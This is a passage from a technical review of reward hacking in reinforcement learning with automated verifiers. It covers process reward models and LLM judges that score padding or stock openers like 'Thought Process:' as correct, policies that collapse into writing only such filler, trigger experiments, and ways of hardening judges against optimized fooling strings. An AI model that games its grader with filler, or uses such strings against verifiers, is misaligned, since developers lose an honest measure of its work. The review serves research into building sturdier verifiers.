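Rewriting or deleting the lowest-scoring step can raise the minimum. If the step that scored 0.3 in the worked example becomes a different wrong step that scores 0.6, the minimum doubles. The edits in the audit all changed the final answer, so they could raise the minimum whenever the final step had the lowest score. Zhang's team found that the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions for four of the PRMs they examined, including Math-Shepherd and a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. The share was much smaller for Qwen's.

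The limits of the minimum are clearer on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. Under the minimum, the search found 19 exploits on MATH-500, nearly half as many as under the mean, although the largest gain was only 0.020. On these harder problems, the minimum reduced the size of the gains much more than the number of exploits, and for the RLHFlow model it did not reduce the number at all.

The minimum also works only if the PRM gives the faulty step a low score. If every step of a wrong solution scores 0.9, the solution also scores 0.9. Zhang's team tested PRMs on solutions with a correct final answer but a faulty step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identified the error in 53.9% of cases on average, and Math-Shepherd in 13.9%. A response with no mathematical claims avoids low-scoring steps. Tiwari and colleagues report that a policy trained on the minimum score of Qwen's PRM ended up writing only a stock opening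 sentence.

Correct solutions can also be scored too low. One mistakenly low step score is enough to give the whole solution a low score, and longer solutions have more chances of receiving one. If each correct step independently has a 1% chance of such an error, about 10% of ten-step solutions and 39% of fifty-step solutions will be affected. Even without these errors, the product falls as steps are added. Five steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.90, while twenty such steps have a product of 0.67. A developer who adopts either readout to resist padding may therefore penalize careful, detailed work.

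### Rewording and the wrong question

Tiwari and colleagues tested a different kind of padding, which makes steps wordier without changing their number. Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, contains thousands of pairs of original and edited solutions based on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with human labels for errors. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and the researchers inspected pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. They scored each solution by its lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and by its last step score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

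| Edit | Desired effect on score | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | None | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More verbose wording | None | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| More concise wording | None | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | None | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | Large fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | Large fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
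| Solution paired with another question | Large fall | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | Large fall | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, and more verbose wording slightly lowered the average score for both models. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have largely overcome the length and style biases of earlier reward models.

The results for the wrong question are less reassuring, but the paper is inconsistent about which model did worse. Its text and plots indicate that Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's stayed high. The averages in its summary table suggest that Qwen's score fell more. It is clearer that Qwen's PRM often gave a high score to sound reasoning about a different problem.

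Two other rows help explain how that could happen. Qwen's score fell by 0.85 when the question had different numbers from the solution, so the model does take the question into account. Yet removing the question lowered its score by only 0.07. Qwen may be checking mainly whether a step contradicts the text before it. A solution about someone's walk to work contradicts a question that gives a different distance, but it does not directly contradict a question about rope.

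Other evidence suggests that PRMs are sensitive to wordiness. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened individual steps without changing their meaning, by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them, and reports that the longer steps consistently received higher scores. The paper also used the minimum step score to pick the best of 16 solutions to MATH500 problems. Correcting a Qwen2.5-Math PRM's scores for length made the chosen solutions 44% shorter and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 49.0%.

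Shorter solutions are expected because the correction subtracts a penalty for length. The higher accuracy is better evidence that length had been misleading the PRM. This result may still be consistent with the tests of wordier solutions, which looked at only one score per solution. A small bias across most steps can have little effect on the minimum score, which reflects only one step. This does not explain the result for Skywork's model, whose last-step score also did not rise. The effect of wordiness probably depends on the PRM and on how the words are added.

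### Strings optimized to raise the score

Tiwari and colleagues optimized each string on eight flawed solutions to AIME competition problems from 2024 and tested it on eight from 2025. The table gives the average scores without a string and with a 100-token string (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes).

| PRM | 2024 solutions, used in the search | 2025 solutions, unseen |
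|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

One string raised the smaller Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions from low to nearly the maximum, and it worked almost as well on solutions that weren't used in the search for it. A 50-token string had a smaller effect, with scores reaching 0.576 on the 2024 solutions and 0.529 on the 2025 ones.

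Both Skywork models use the last-step readout, so only the last step's score counts. The researchers placed the string at the end, where it could directly influence that score, but the larger model's score still rose by less than 0.1. The string's effect therefore depended on the PRM as well as the readout.

For Qwen's model, the researchers put the string between the question and the solution because they reasoned that text after the first wrong step would have no influence. This is the same property of the minimum that blocks appended padding. The string lowered the score even there. They suggest that raising the score of one step lowered the scores of others.

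This result is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem. The search ended at a score of 0.437, below the 0.658 with nothing added, so it failed to find even a string that kept the score from falling. A better search might succeed. The averages are also imprecise because each set has only eight solutions, as the large difference between Qwen's two starting scores suggests.

### Why the two studies of Qwen's model differ

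Tiwari and colleagues found that more verbose wording hardly affected Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, while Shihab and Afrin found that padding could raise the same model's score for a wrong solution by 0.294. The studies differ in how they read out the score and in the kind of padding they use. Results from *EST-PRM* help separate the effects of these two differences, although its confident phrases only roughly approximate wordier steps.

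| Padding | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within steps | Average change of −0.01 with verbose wording (Tiwari and colleagues) | 13.9% of scores rose by more than 10% with confident phrases (Shihab and colleagues) |
| Extra steps | 1 exploit in 107 problems (Shihab and Afrin) | 44 exploits in 107 problems (Shihab and Afrin); 47.6% of scores rose by more than 10% (Shihab and colleagues) |

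Effects are large only when steps are added and the solution's score is the mean of its step scores. Rewording can raise the mean only by raising the scores of existing steps. Adding steps changes the weights in the average, so it can raise the mean even if the PRM scores each step in the same way as before. The same model can therefore show a large effect from added steps but not from rewording.

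The studies also summarize their results differently. An average change describes a typical edit, while the audit looked for the most successful ones. Only 44 of the audit's 4,815 edits under the mean (0.9%) were exploits, so its average edit might have looked harmless too. The successful edits matter more when a developer picks the highest-scoring solution from many candidates.

Neither study used the product of the step scores, which is the developers' default way to score a full solution with this model. The formula implies that appended steps could not raise the product, so the 44 exploits are stronger evidence of the risk of averaging step scores than of a weakness in the model's recommended setup. Testing verbose wording under the mean would require no new solutions, because the pairs in PRM-BiasBench could be rescored.

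## Training a model against a verifier that accepts filler

During training, a policy may never write the filler that its verifier wrongly accepts, or it may end up writing only that filler. Several research groups have trained policies against flawed verifiers and compared the reward with the policy's true accuracy. Some of these policies stopped solving problems entirely, while others lost little accuracy even when the verifier accepted half of their wrong answers.

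### A policy that wrote only opening phrases

Zhao and colleagues came across the master keys during an otherwise ordinary RLVR run. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, generated four responses to each of 30,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them. They trained the policy with REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO that also makes rewarded responses more likely.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. At the same time, the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, rose sharply. The training included a small penalty on this divergence, but it was too weak to keep the policy close to the original model.

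The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." These two and the similar openers that Zhao and colleagues list make up 99.2% of the responses. None of them contains an answer, so the policy's true accuracy was below 1%, while the judge's estimate was about 90%.

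The judge accepts several master keys at nearly the same rate, so the reward alone does not explain why one phrase took over, and chance probably plays a part. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Li and colleagues trained policies on MATH against a judge, using ten random seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. A single run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

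### One policy, several verifiers

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several verifiers. They trained mainly on the DeepScaleR problems, with 1,024 questions per step and eight responses to each. A rule-based checker examined every response first. A language model then reviewed only the responses the checker had rejected, to recover correct answers written in unusual forms.

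Using a language model to recheck responses that the rules reject helps recognize correct answers but does not protect against filler. The rules reject a lone "{", but the response then goes to the language model, which decides the reward.

To measure the oracle reward, the researchers had the policy answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They repeated the experiment on a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. The first two columns of the table show the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run. The last column shows the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

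| Verifier used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding an off-the-shelf model to the rules raised the DeepScaleR score by 2.3 points. Fine-tuning that model produced R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which recognized more of the correct answers that the rules had missed. With this verifier, the training reward jumped around step 450, but the oracle reward then fell steeply. The policy had started submitting single characters such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text.

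The score of 55.6 does not reflect this collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint. A developer who monitored the benchmarks and kept that checkpoint would have missed the improvement expected from the better verifier but lost little else. On the other two datasets, the training reward diverged from the oracle reward earlier, at about step 400 and step 200. The policy trained on WebInstruct-Verified scored slightly lower on science questions than it had before training.

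Fine-tuning alone does not explain the failure. General-Verifier is also a fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning, and training with it went well on all three datasets, even though some kinds of filler fool it. The rate of wrong acceptance is not a sufficient explanation either. In the replacement tests, the off-the-shelf model accepted single symbols almost as often as its fine-tuned version did, but the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the flaw. Luck may also have played a part, since half of the runs by Li and colleagues did not collapse.

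In another run on DeepScaleR, the researchers combined the rules with the discriminative verifier xVerify-3B-Ia. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. At step 550, the policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 20.4% for the off-the-shelf model's best checkpoint. The run continued for about 100 steps past the point where the policy had begun to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in an earlier run, but the policy could still have learned to exploit the new verifier in a longer run.

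### Rewards from a process reward model

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems, using a process reward model (PRM) as the only source of reward. They did this once with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

With Skywork's PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the PRM to find.

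This sentence is almost identical to one of Zhao and colleagues' master keys, although their judge had a reference answer and the PRM did not. The policy may discover such openers easily because many ordinary solutions already begin with them, so it only has to stop after the first sentence.

To find out how much of the reward from Skywork's PRM depended on style, the researchers took the trained policy's solutions to AIME problems from 2025 and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

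- 0.246 for the original policy's solutions
- 0.641 for the trained policy's solutions
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rephrasing

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The researchers attribute this part to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so it does not show a gain in correct reasoning. The PRM may have been rewarding features of the content, such as the number or type of steps, that had little to do with getting the answer right.

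The experiment was a severe test because a small model can solve hardly any AIME problems. Even a perfect verifier would have given it very little reward. A policy that could already solve a fair share of its training problems would have earned more reward by solving them.

### Why random errors mostly cancel out

All of these policies exploited a pattern in the verifier's errors. Theories of noisy rewards often assume instead that errors are random, so every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted, whatever it contains, and every correct response has the same chance of being rejected.

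Let r* be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response earns an average reward equal to the FPR, and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. Since J = 1 − FPR − FNR, a single formula covers both cases:

average reward = FPR + J × r*

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the group from each response's reward. If a share m of the group is correct, the mean is FPR + J × m on average. The subtraction gives

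(FPR + J × r*) − (FPR + J × m) = J × (r* − m)

The FPR cancels out because it raises every response's reward and the group mean by the same amount. This leaves the signal from a perfect verifier, multiplied by J.

For example, suppose a policy writes eight responses, two of them correct. A perfect verifier gives a mean reward of 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. A verifier with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 5% gives an average reward of 0.95 to correct responses and 0.30 to wrong ones. The mean is then 0.4625, so the differences from it are +0.4875 and −0.1625. Both are 65% of their size under the perfect verifier, which matches J (1 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.65).

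GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rescales the signal again by the same factor for every response in the group. If J is positive, the policy therefore still learns in the right direction on average, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

Filler violates the assumption behind this result. Suppose the same verifier accepts "Thought process:" 90% of the time, and this phrase replaces one of the six wrong responses in the example. The mean reward becomes 0.5375. On average, a correct response now scores 0.41 above the mean, the phrase 0.36 above, and an ordinary wrong response 0.24 below. Training therefore encourages the empty response almost as strongly as a correct one. J for ordinary responses is still 0.65, so it does not reveal the problem.

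### How much random noise training tolerates

Experiments with random errors broadly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi summarize several of them. In *Rate or Fate?*, policies trained on programming tasks learned when J was positive, stalled when it was zero, and collapsed when it was negative. With J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without noise.

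Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of their training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. This left an overall J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct.

Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation result within 2 points of a noise-free run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The formula for the advantage may explain the difference. If all the responses in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from it. Reversing only one of those rewards makes a wrong response look better than the others.

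These results are the strongest argument that an imperfect verifier is good enough. If its errors only slow learning, a developer can use a cheap verifier and train for longer.

Training tolerates even random errors only up to a point. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. If learning is merely slower, a developer with a fixed training budget still may not have time to make up the delay.

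A more basic limitation is that real verifiers do not make their errors at random. Plesner and colleagues also trained with language models as verifiers. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, progress leveled off and the best reward was 0.704. The best reward with a 30-billion-parameter verifier was 0.871.

### Triggers in an exact checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with an exact checker and added one error at a time to isolate each error's effect. This is hard to do in runs with real verifiers, because judges make many kinds of mistakes and the oracle reward usually comes from another fallible model.

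The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four responses to each. The oracle reward came from the exact checker without the added error.

Some of the added errors were random, and others depended on a trigger, a feature of the response that always makes the verifier err. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

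| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
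| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues group the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends close to the accuracy it would have reached with an exact checker. Most of the random errors caused delays. Wrongly rejecting a common format also caused a delay, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

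Accuracy rose and then plateaued too early when the verifier accepted approximate answers or the word "Certainly". Once nearly every response triggers the verifier's error, nearly every reward is 1. In most groups, every reward then equals the group mean, so the advantages are zero and the policy has almost nothing left to learn from. With approximate answers, the FPR was close to 100% by about step 50.

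Qwen probably learned less before the plateau than the table suggests. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 64.3% with the "Certainly" trigger, but the untrained model already reached 53.3% with less random sampling. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

Accuracy falls in a collapse. With the "python" trigger, the policy wrote code that looked like Python, which it could not run, and made up the output. For the problem above, it gave −33.0534, but the correct answer is 79.637. With "Certainly", the policy began with the word and then solved the problem as usual, mostly correctly.

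The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the task was always the same kind of arithmetic, and the researchers chose the triggers.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Both words earned full reward every time, so the reward cannot explain why one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what tends to accompany each trigger. They define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

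C(t) = the average of A* over all responses that contain t

where A* is the advantage that a response would have if the exact checker gave all the rewards. A positive C(t) means that responses with the trigger are more often correct than the other responses to the same question. A negative C(t) means they are more often wrong.

With the exact checker, if two of the four responses in a group are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears only in the two correct responses then has a conditional advantage of +1. If it appears in one correct response and one wrong response, its conditional advantage is 0.

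The researchers also expected the outcome to depend on how often the policy wrote the trigger before training. To test both factors, they sampled 9,216 responses from OLMo3-7B and looked for sequences of three tokens that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 policies, each with a different sequence as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the results:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
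|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in mostly correct solutions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in mostly correct solutions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve problems without the phrase |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage, whether common or rare, led to a plateau because the policy learned them along with correct solutions. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage did little harm and became rarer during training.

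Correct solutions probably spread first, which would explain the last result. Responses with "let me verify" always earned full reward, but so did correct solutions, which were more common at the start. Once most responses in a group are correct, a response with the trigger earns no more than the others, and training no longer favors it.

The same reasoning helps explain why different kinds of filler have different effects. A master key that replaces the whole solution is always wrong, so its conditional advantage is negative whenever some of the other responses are correct. If the policy writes it often enough, training should collapse, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. When filler such as "Certainly" comes before a real solution, the solution can still be correct, so training should plateau instead.

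A plateau is less dramatic but could be harder to notice, because the responses look normal and accuracy has improved. A developer without an oracle reward might conclude that the policy has reached the limit of its ability.

### Errors that are hard to exploit

Some of the added errors did little damage even though they followed a fixed rule. In one appendix experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers whenever the response's length fell within a certain range. The false positive rate stayed below 30% in most of these runs, and the errors only delayed training. Apparently, the policies could not easily control the exact length of their responses.

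The exceptions were wide ranges, which are easier to hit, and ranges around 300, close to the average response length in a run with the exact checker. In some of these runs, the FPR rose to about 50% and progress began to level off.

This is mildly reassuring about length bias, but the experiment covers only verifiers that favor a particular range of lengths. A verifier that scored longer responses higher without limit would be easier to exploit, because the policy could keep raising its score just by adding length.

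Triggers that worked only some of the time were also less harmful. When "python" caused a wrong acceptance 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. One run started to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with the exact checker.

Many real judges accept a given master key well under 80% of the time, but this result does not imply that they are safer, because a judge with a low average may still accept the key consistently on some questions. For example, a judge that accepts a colon on half of the questions may accept it every time on those questions. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the colon would then be a fully reliable trigger on half of the training set.

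The result depends on the policy as well as the verifier. When training started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the "python" trigger had no effect because the policy never wrote the word, although the same verifier had ruined the two base models. But with "Certainly" as the trigger, the instruction-tuned model leveled off at a much lower accuracy than the base models.

Policies can also use filler to avoid having correct answers rejected. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English, which at the start included almost every correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B kept writing in English but inserted repetitive words that made the program misclassify its responses. Both models then learned to solve the problems, but later than usual.

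Even when a policy exploits a trigger, occasional rewards from an exact checker can limit the damage. Using the exact checker in one step out of ten was enough to prevent most of the harm from triggers that cause a plateau, but preventing collapse with "python" required using it in every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct work. The flawed verifier then accepted every answer and provided no useful training signal, so the policy learned only from the exact checker's rewards.

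### Weak tests that barely affected learning

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides the clearest evidence that repeatable false positives don't always ruin training. The study used programming tasks, with a fixed set of tests as the verifier. A weak set accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are not random.

The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained on 250 tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Five runs were rewarded using MBPP's original tests (about three per task), and five using an extended set (about 105 per task). Each run lasted 400 steps. The extended tests measured the final accuracy of all ten runs on 292 other tasks.

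The policies trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On the other tasks, they scored only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval, 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). Both versions improved on the original model.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the weak tests rewarded the policy only for incorrect programs. Yet the share of rewarded programs that were false positives hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The share also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models.

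The most likely explanation is that the policy had no simple trigger to learn. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another. They were genuine attempts with bugs, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. When a group contained both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, they all earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong ones.

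The small difference is less reassuring than it seems, because training with either set of tests raised accuracy on held-out MBPP tasks by less than 3 points, which left little improvement for a bad verifier to reduce. The study's own conclusion is limited to models of this size and training runs of this length. Stronger policies might also find ways to pass weak tests without seriously attempting the task.

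### When wrong acceptance ruins training

The formula for random errors also gives a rough condition for when filler pays. Suppose the policy has a probability x of solving a question when it makes an honest attempt. The attempt earns an average reward of FPR + J × x, where both measures refer to ordinary answers. If the verifier accepts a piece of filler with probability f, submitting the filler pays better when

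f > FPR + J × x

For the verifier with an FPR of 30% and a J of 0.65, filler that is accepted 90% of the time earns more reward on average than trying to solve the question, if the policy solves that question less than about 92% of the time. Filler that is accepted 30% of the time never earns more. Random errors are therefore mostly harmless, because every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance.

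The condition also implies that the risk of the policy learning to produce filler is greatest on hard questions. If the policy never solves a question, training favors any filler that the verifier accepts more often than an ordinary wrong answer. The AIME runs by Tiwari and colleagues were close to this case.

Training can reward filler only after the policy writes it, so an incentive alone is not enough for the policy to learn to use it. At first, the "python" trigger that worked half of the time earned more reward on average than honest attempts, which were correct only about 20% of the time. The policies still learned to solve the problems, presumably because their accuracy passed 50% before the trigger could spread.

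A verifier's errors therefore ruin training when the policy already writes the wrongly accepted text fairly often, that text earns more reward than an honest attempt, and the policy writes it instead of solving the problem. If the text can accompany a correct solution, training is more likely to plateau. If the policy cannot reliably trigger the error, as with random noise or the bugs that the weak tests missed, training is usually slower or the reward is inflated, but the policy still learns.

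## Training and redesigning verifiers to reject filler

Making a verifier accept filler less often reduces the reward for producing it. An easy way to do this on mathematics is to leave the question out of the verifier's prompt. Most other fixes retrain the verifier on text that fools it, labeled as wrong. The retrained verifier may learn to reject only the kinds of filler it has seen, or it may become so strict that it also rejects correct solutions.

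### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM after their own policy had learned to write only opening phrases. The recipe has four steps:

1. Take 160,000 existing examples. Each contains a question, a reference answer, a response from Qwen2.5-7B and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
2. Pick 20,000 of the questions at random and have GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. Keep only the first sentence of each new solution and label it NO. These sentences typically announce what the solution will do, for example that it will find the mode, median and average of some donations.
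4. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or its 32-billion-parameter version on all 180,000 examples, so that it learns to output the labeled verdict.

The researchers checked that the added examples did not overlap with their ten master keys. After training, the 7B model accepted the keys only 0.1% of the time on average. It also rejected nearly all lone punctuation marks, even though the added examples were all sentences.

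Multi-sub RM is the same 7B model trained on only the original 160,000 examples, so it shows how much the 20,000 first sentences contributed. Its average was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model, which had a different prompt. Ordinary training on labeled responses may therefore account for most of the improvement, and the first sentences may have removed most of the remaining errors.

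Master-RM's advantage over Multi-sub RM almost disappeared on strings that Li and colleagues later found by searching other models. Depending on the test set, at least one string fooled Master-RM on 2.3% to 9.6% of questions and Multi-sub RM on 2.3% to 10.8%. Neither model accepted a wrong answer when the same strings followed it.

It is not fully known how often Master-RM rejects correct answers. Zhao and colleagues report agreement and accuracy, which combine wrong rejections with wrong acceptances. The 7B model agreed with human labels about as well as Multi-sub RM did (kappa of 0.90 against 0.91). Its accuracy was slightly lower on VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers with reference answers (94.5% against 95.0%), but higher on the harder version (84.4% against 82.5%). Li and colleagues found that it rejected only 0.25% of correct answers, but these were reference answers with at most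 a short introduction, which are easy to recognize. All of these tests used fixed responses, so they do not show what a policy would learn from Master-RM's rewards.

### Hardening judges with strings from a search

Li and colleagues also used their strings to train judges to reject them. For each judge, they built 10,000 training examples. Half were correct, consisting of reference answers usually preceded by a phrase such as "So we get". The other half were incorrect and divided about equally among strings alone, wrong answers, and strings placed in a sentence such as "Therefore, the final answer is …". The researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the judge's original weights unchanged.

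To test whether the judges had learned more than the training strings, the researchers trained each judge on strings found with models from its own family (Llama or Qwen) and tested it on strings from both its own and other families. They compared choosing training strings at random with sorting them into nine types, such as imitations of conversation markers or of the prompt's headings, and using each type equally often. The table gives any-string FPRs.

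| Judge | Training strings | FPR, same family | FPR, other families | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% | 1.5% |
| Omni-Judge | Random | 0.0% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| Omni-Judge | Equal types | 0.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | None | 4.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | Random | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Multi-sub RM | Equal types | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
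| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Random | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Equal types | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Hardening nearly eliminated false positives on strings from the judge's own family, but random selection did not help Omni-Judge against strings from other families. The rejection rates for correct answers are low partly because those answers had the same simple format as in training, so they give little information about how often judges wrongly reject full solutions.

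A judge could pass these tests just by detecting suspicious strings, so the researchers also tested the hardened Omni-Judge on ordinary wrong answers. It accepted 9 of 11,400 on MATH.

The hardened judges did less well when the researchers repeated the search with a different random seed, which produced 3,954 new strings. The any-string FPR was 8.75% for Multi-sub RM and 10.25% for Qwen3-30B, both hardened with randomly selected strings. For Omni-Judge, it was 31% after hardening with randomly selected strings and 12.25% after hardening with an equal mix of string types. Some of the increase for the two Qwen-based judges may be because the new pool was about nine times larger than their earlier one and included strings from a Qwen model. Without results for the original judges on the same strings, it is also unclear how much the hardening helped.

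These new strings came from searches on general-purpose models. When Li and colleagues sampled candidate strings from the hardened judges themselves, none of 50 fooled Omni-Judge and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B. Multi-sub RM accepted 18 of 685, of which 15 contained a fake "Reference Answer" heading followed by a wrong answer and one was correct. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence because the sample is small and the judge tends to generate attempted answers rather than filler.

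### Why variety helped one judge more than another

For Omni-Judge, the choice of training strings mattered more than their number. The table shows its FPR on strings from other families, which was 30.4% before hardening.

| Strings used to harden Omni-Judge | FPR | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each of a different type | 1.3% | 16.5% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% | 0% |
| 20, from several types | 12.5% | 0% |
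| 50, from several types | 99.9% | 0% |
| 10 that fooled the most prompts | 98.2% | 0% |
| 10 master keys | 15.0% | 0% |
| 265, each type used equally often | 10.0% | 0% |
| 265, picked at random | 32.3% | 0% |

Ten varied strings worked much better than the ten most successful ones. With only five strings, the false positive rate was even lower, but the judge rejected about one in six correct answers. Li and colleagues call the set of ten master keys the Master-RM recipe, although Zhao and colleagues had kept those keys out of Master-RM's training data.

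Random selection failed because only two of the 265 strings in the pool imitated the "Reference Answer" heading, while 130 were short fragments of ordinary text or formatting and 100 were built around one kind of conversation marker. Random selection would therefore use the heading imitations in less than 1% of cases, while selecting each type equally often would use them in 11%. After random selection, these imitations caused 99% of the failures on the Multi-subject RLVR questions. Selecting each type equally often cut the FPR on those questions from 71.7% to 17.0%.

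The failure with 50 strings is harder to explain. Li and colleagues note that 41 of the 50 came from two types. But the two largest types made up 87% of the full pool, and random selection from that pool gave a far lower FPR. The researchers trained the judge only once in each setting, so chance may have played a part. Even so, several of these attempts left the judge much easier to fool than before, which is a clear practical risk.

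On Multi-sub RM, the FPR stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% whether the researchers used 5, 10, 20 or 50 strings. They attribute this to the more even mix of types among strings found with Qwen models. However, this judge's FPR started at 1.5%, so it had little room to vary. Qwen3-30B is better evidence for their explanation, because random selection alone from the Qwen strings reduced its FPR from 98.3% to 0.4%.

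### Training a policy against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues tested hardening while training a policy as well as on fixed examples. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 problems for 500 steps, producing 8,000 responses per run. Half of the runs used the original Qwen3-30B as the judge, and half used the version hardened with random strings. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

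| Result over ten runs | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median wrong acceptances per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Mean wrong acceptances per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
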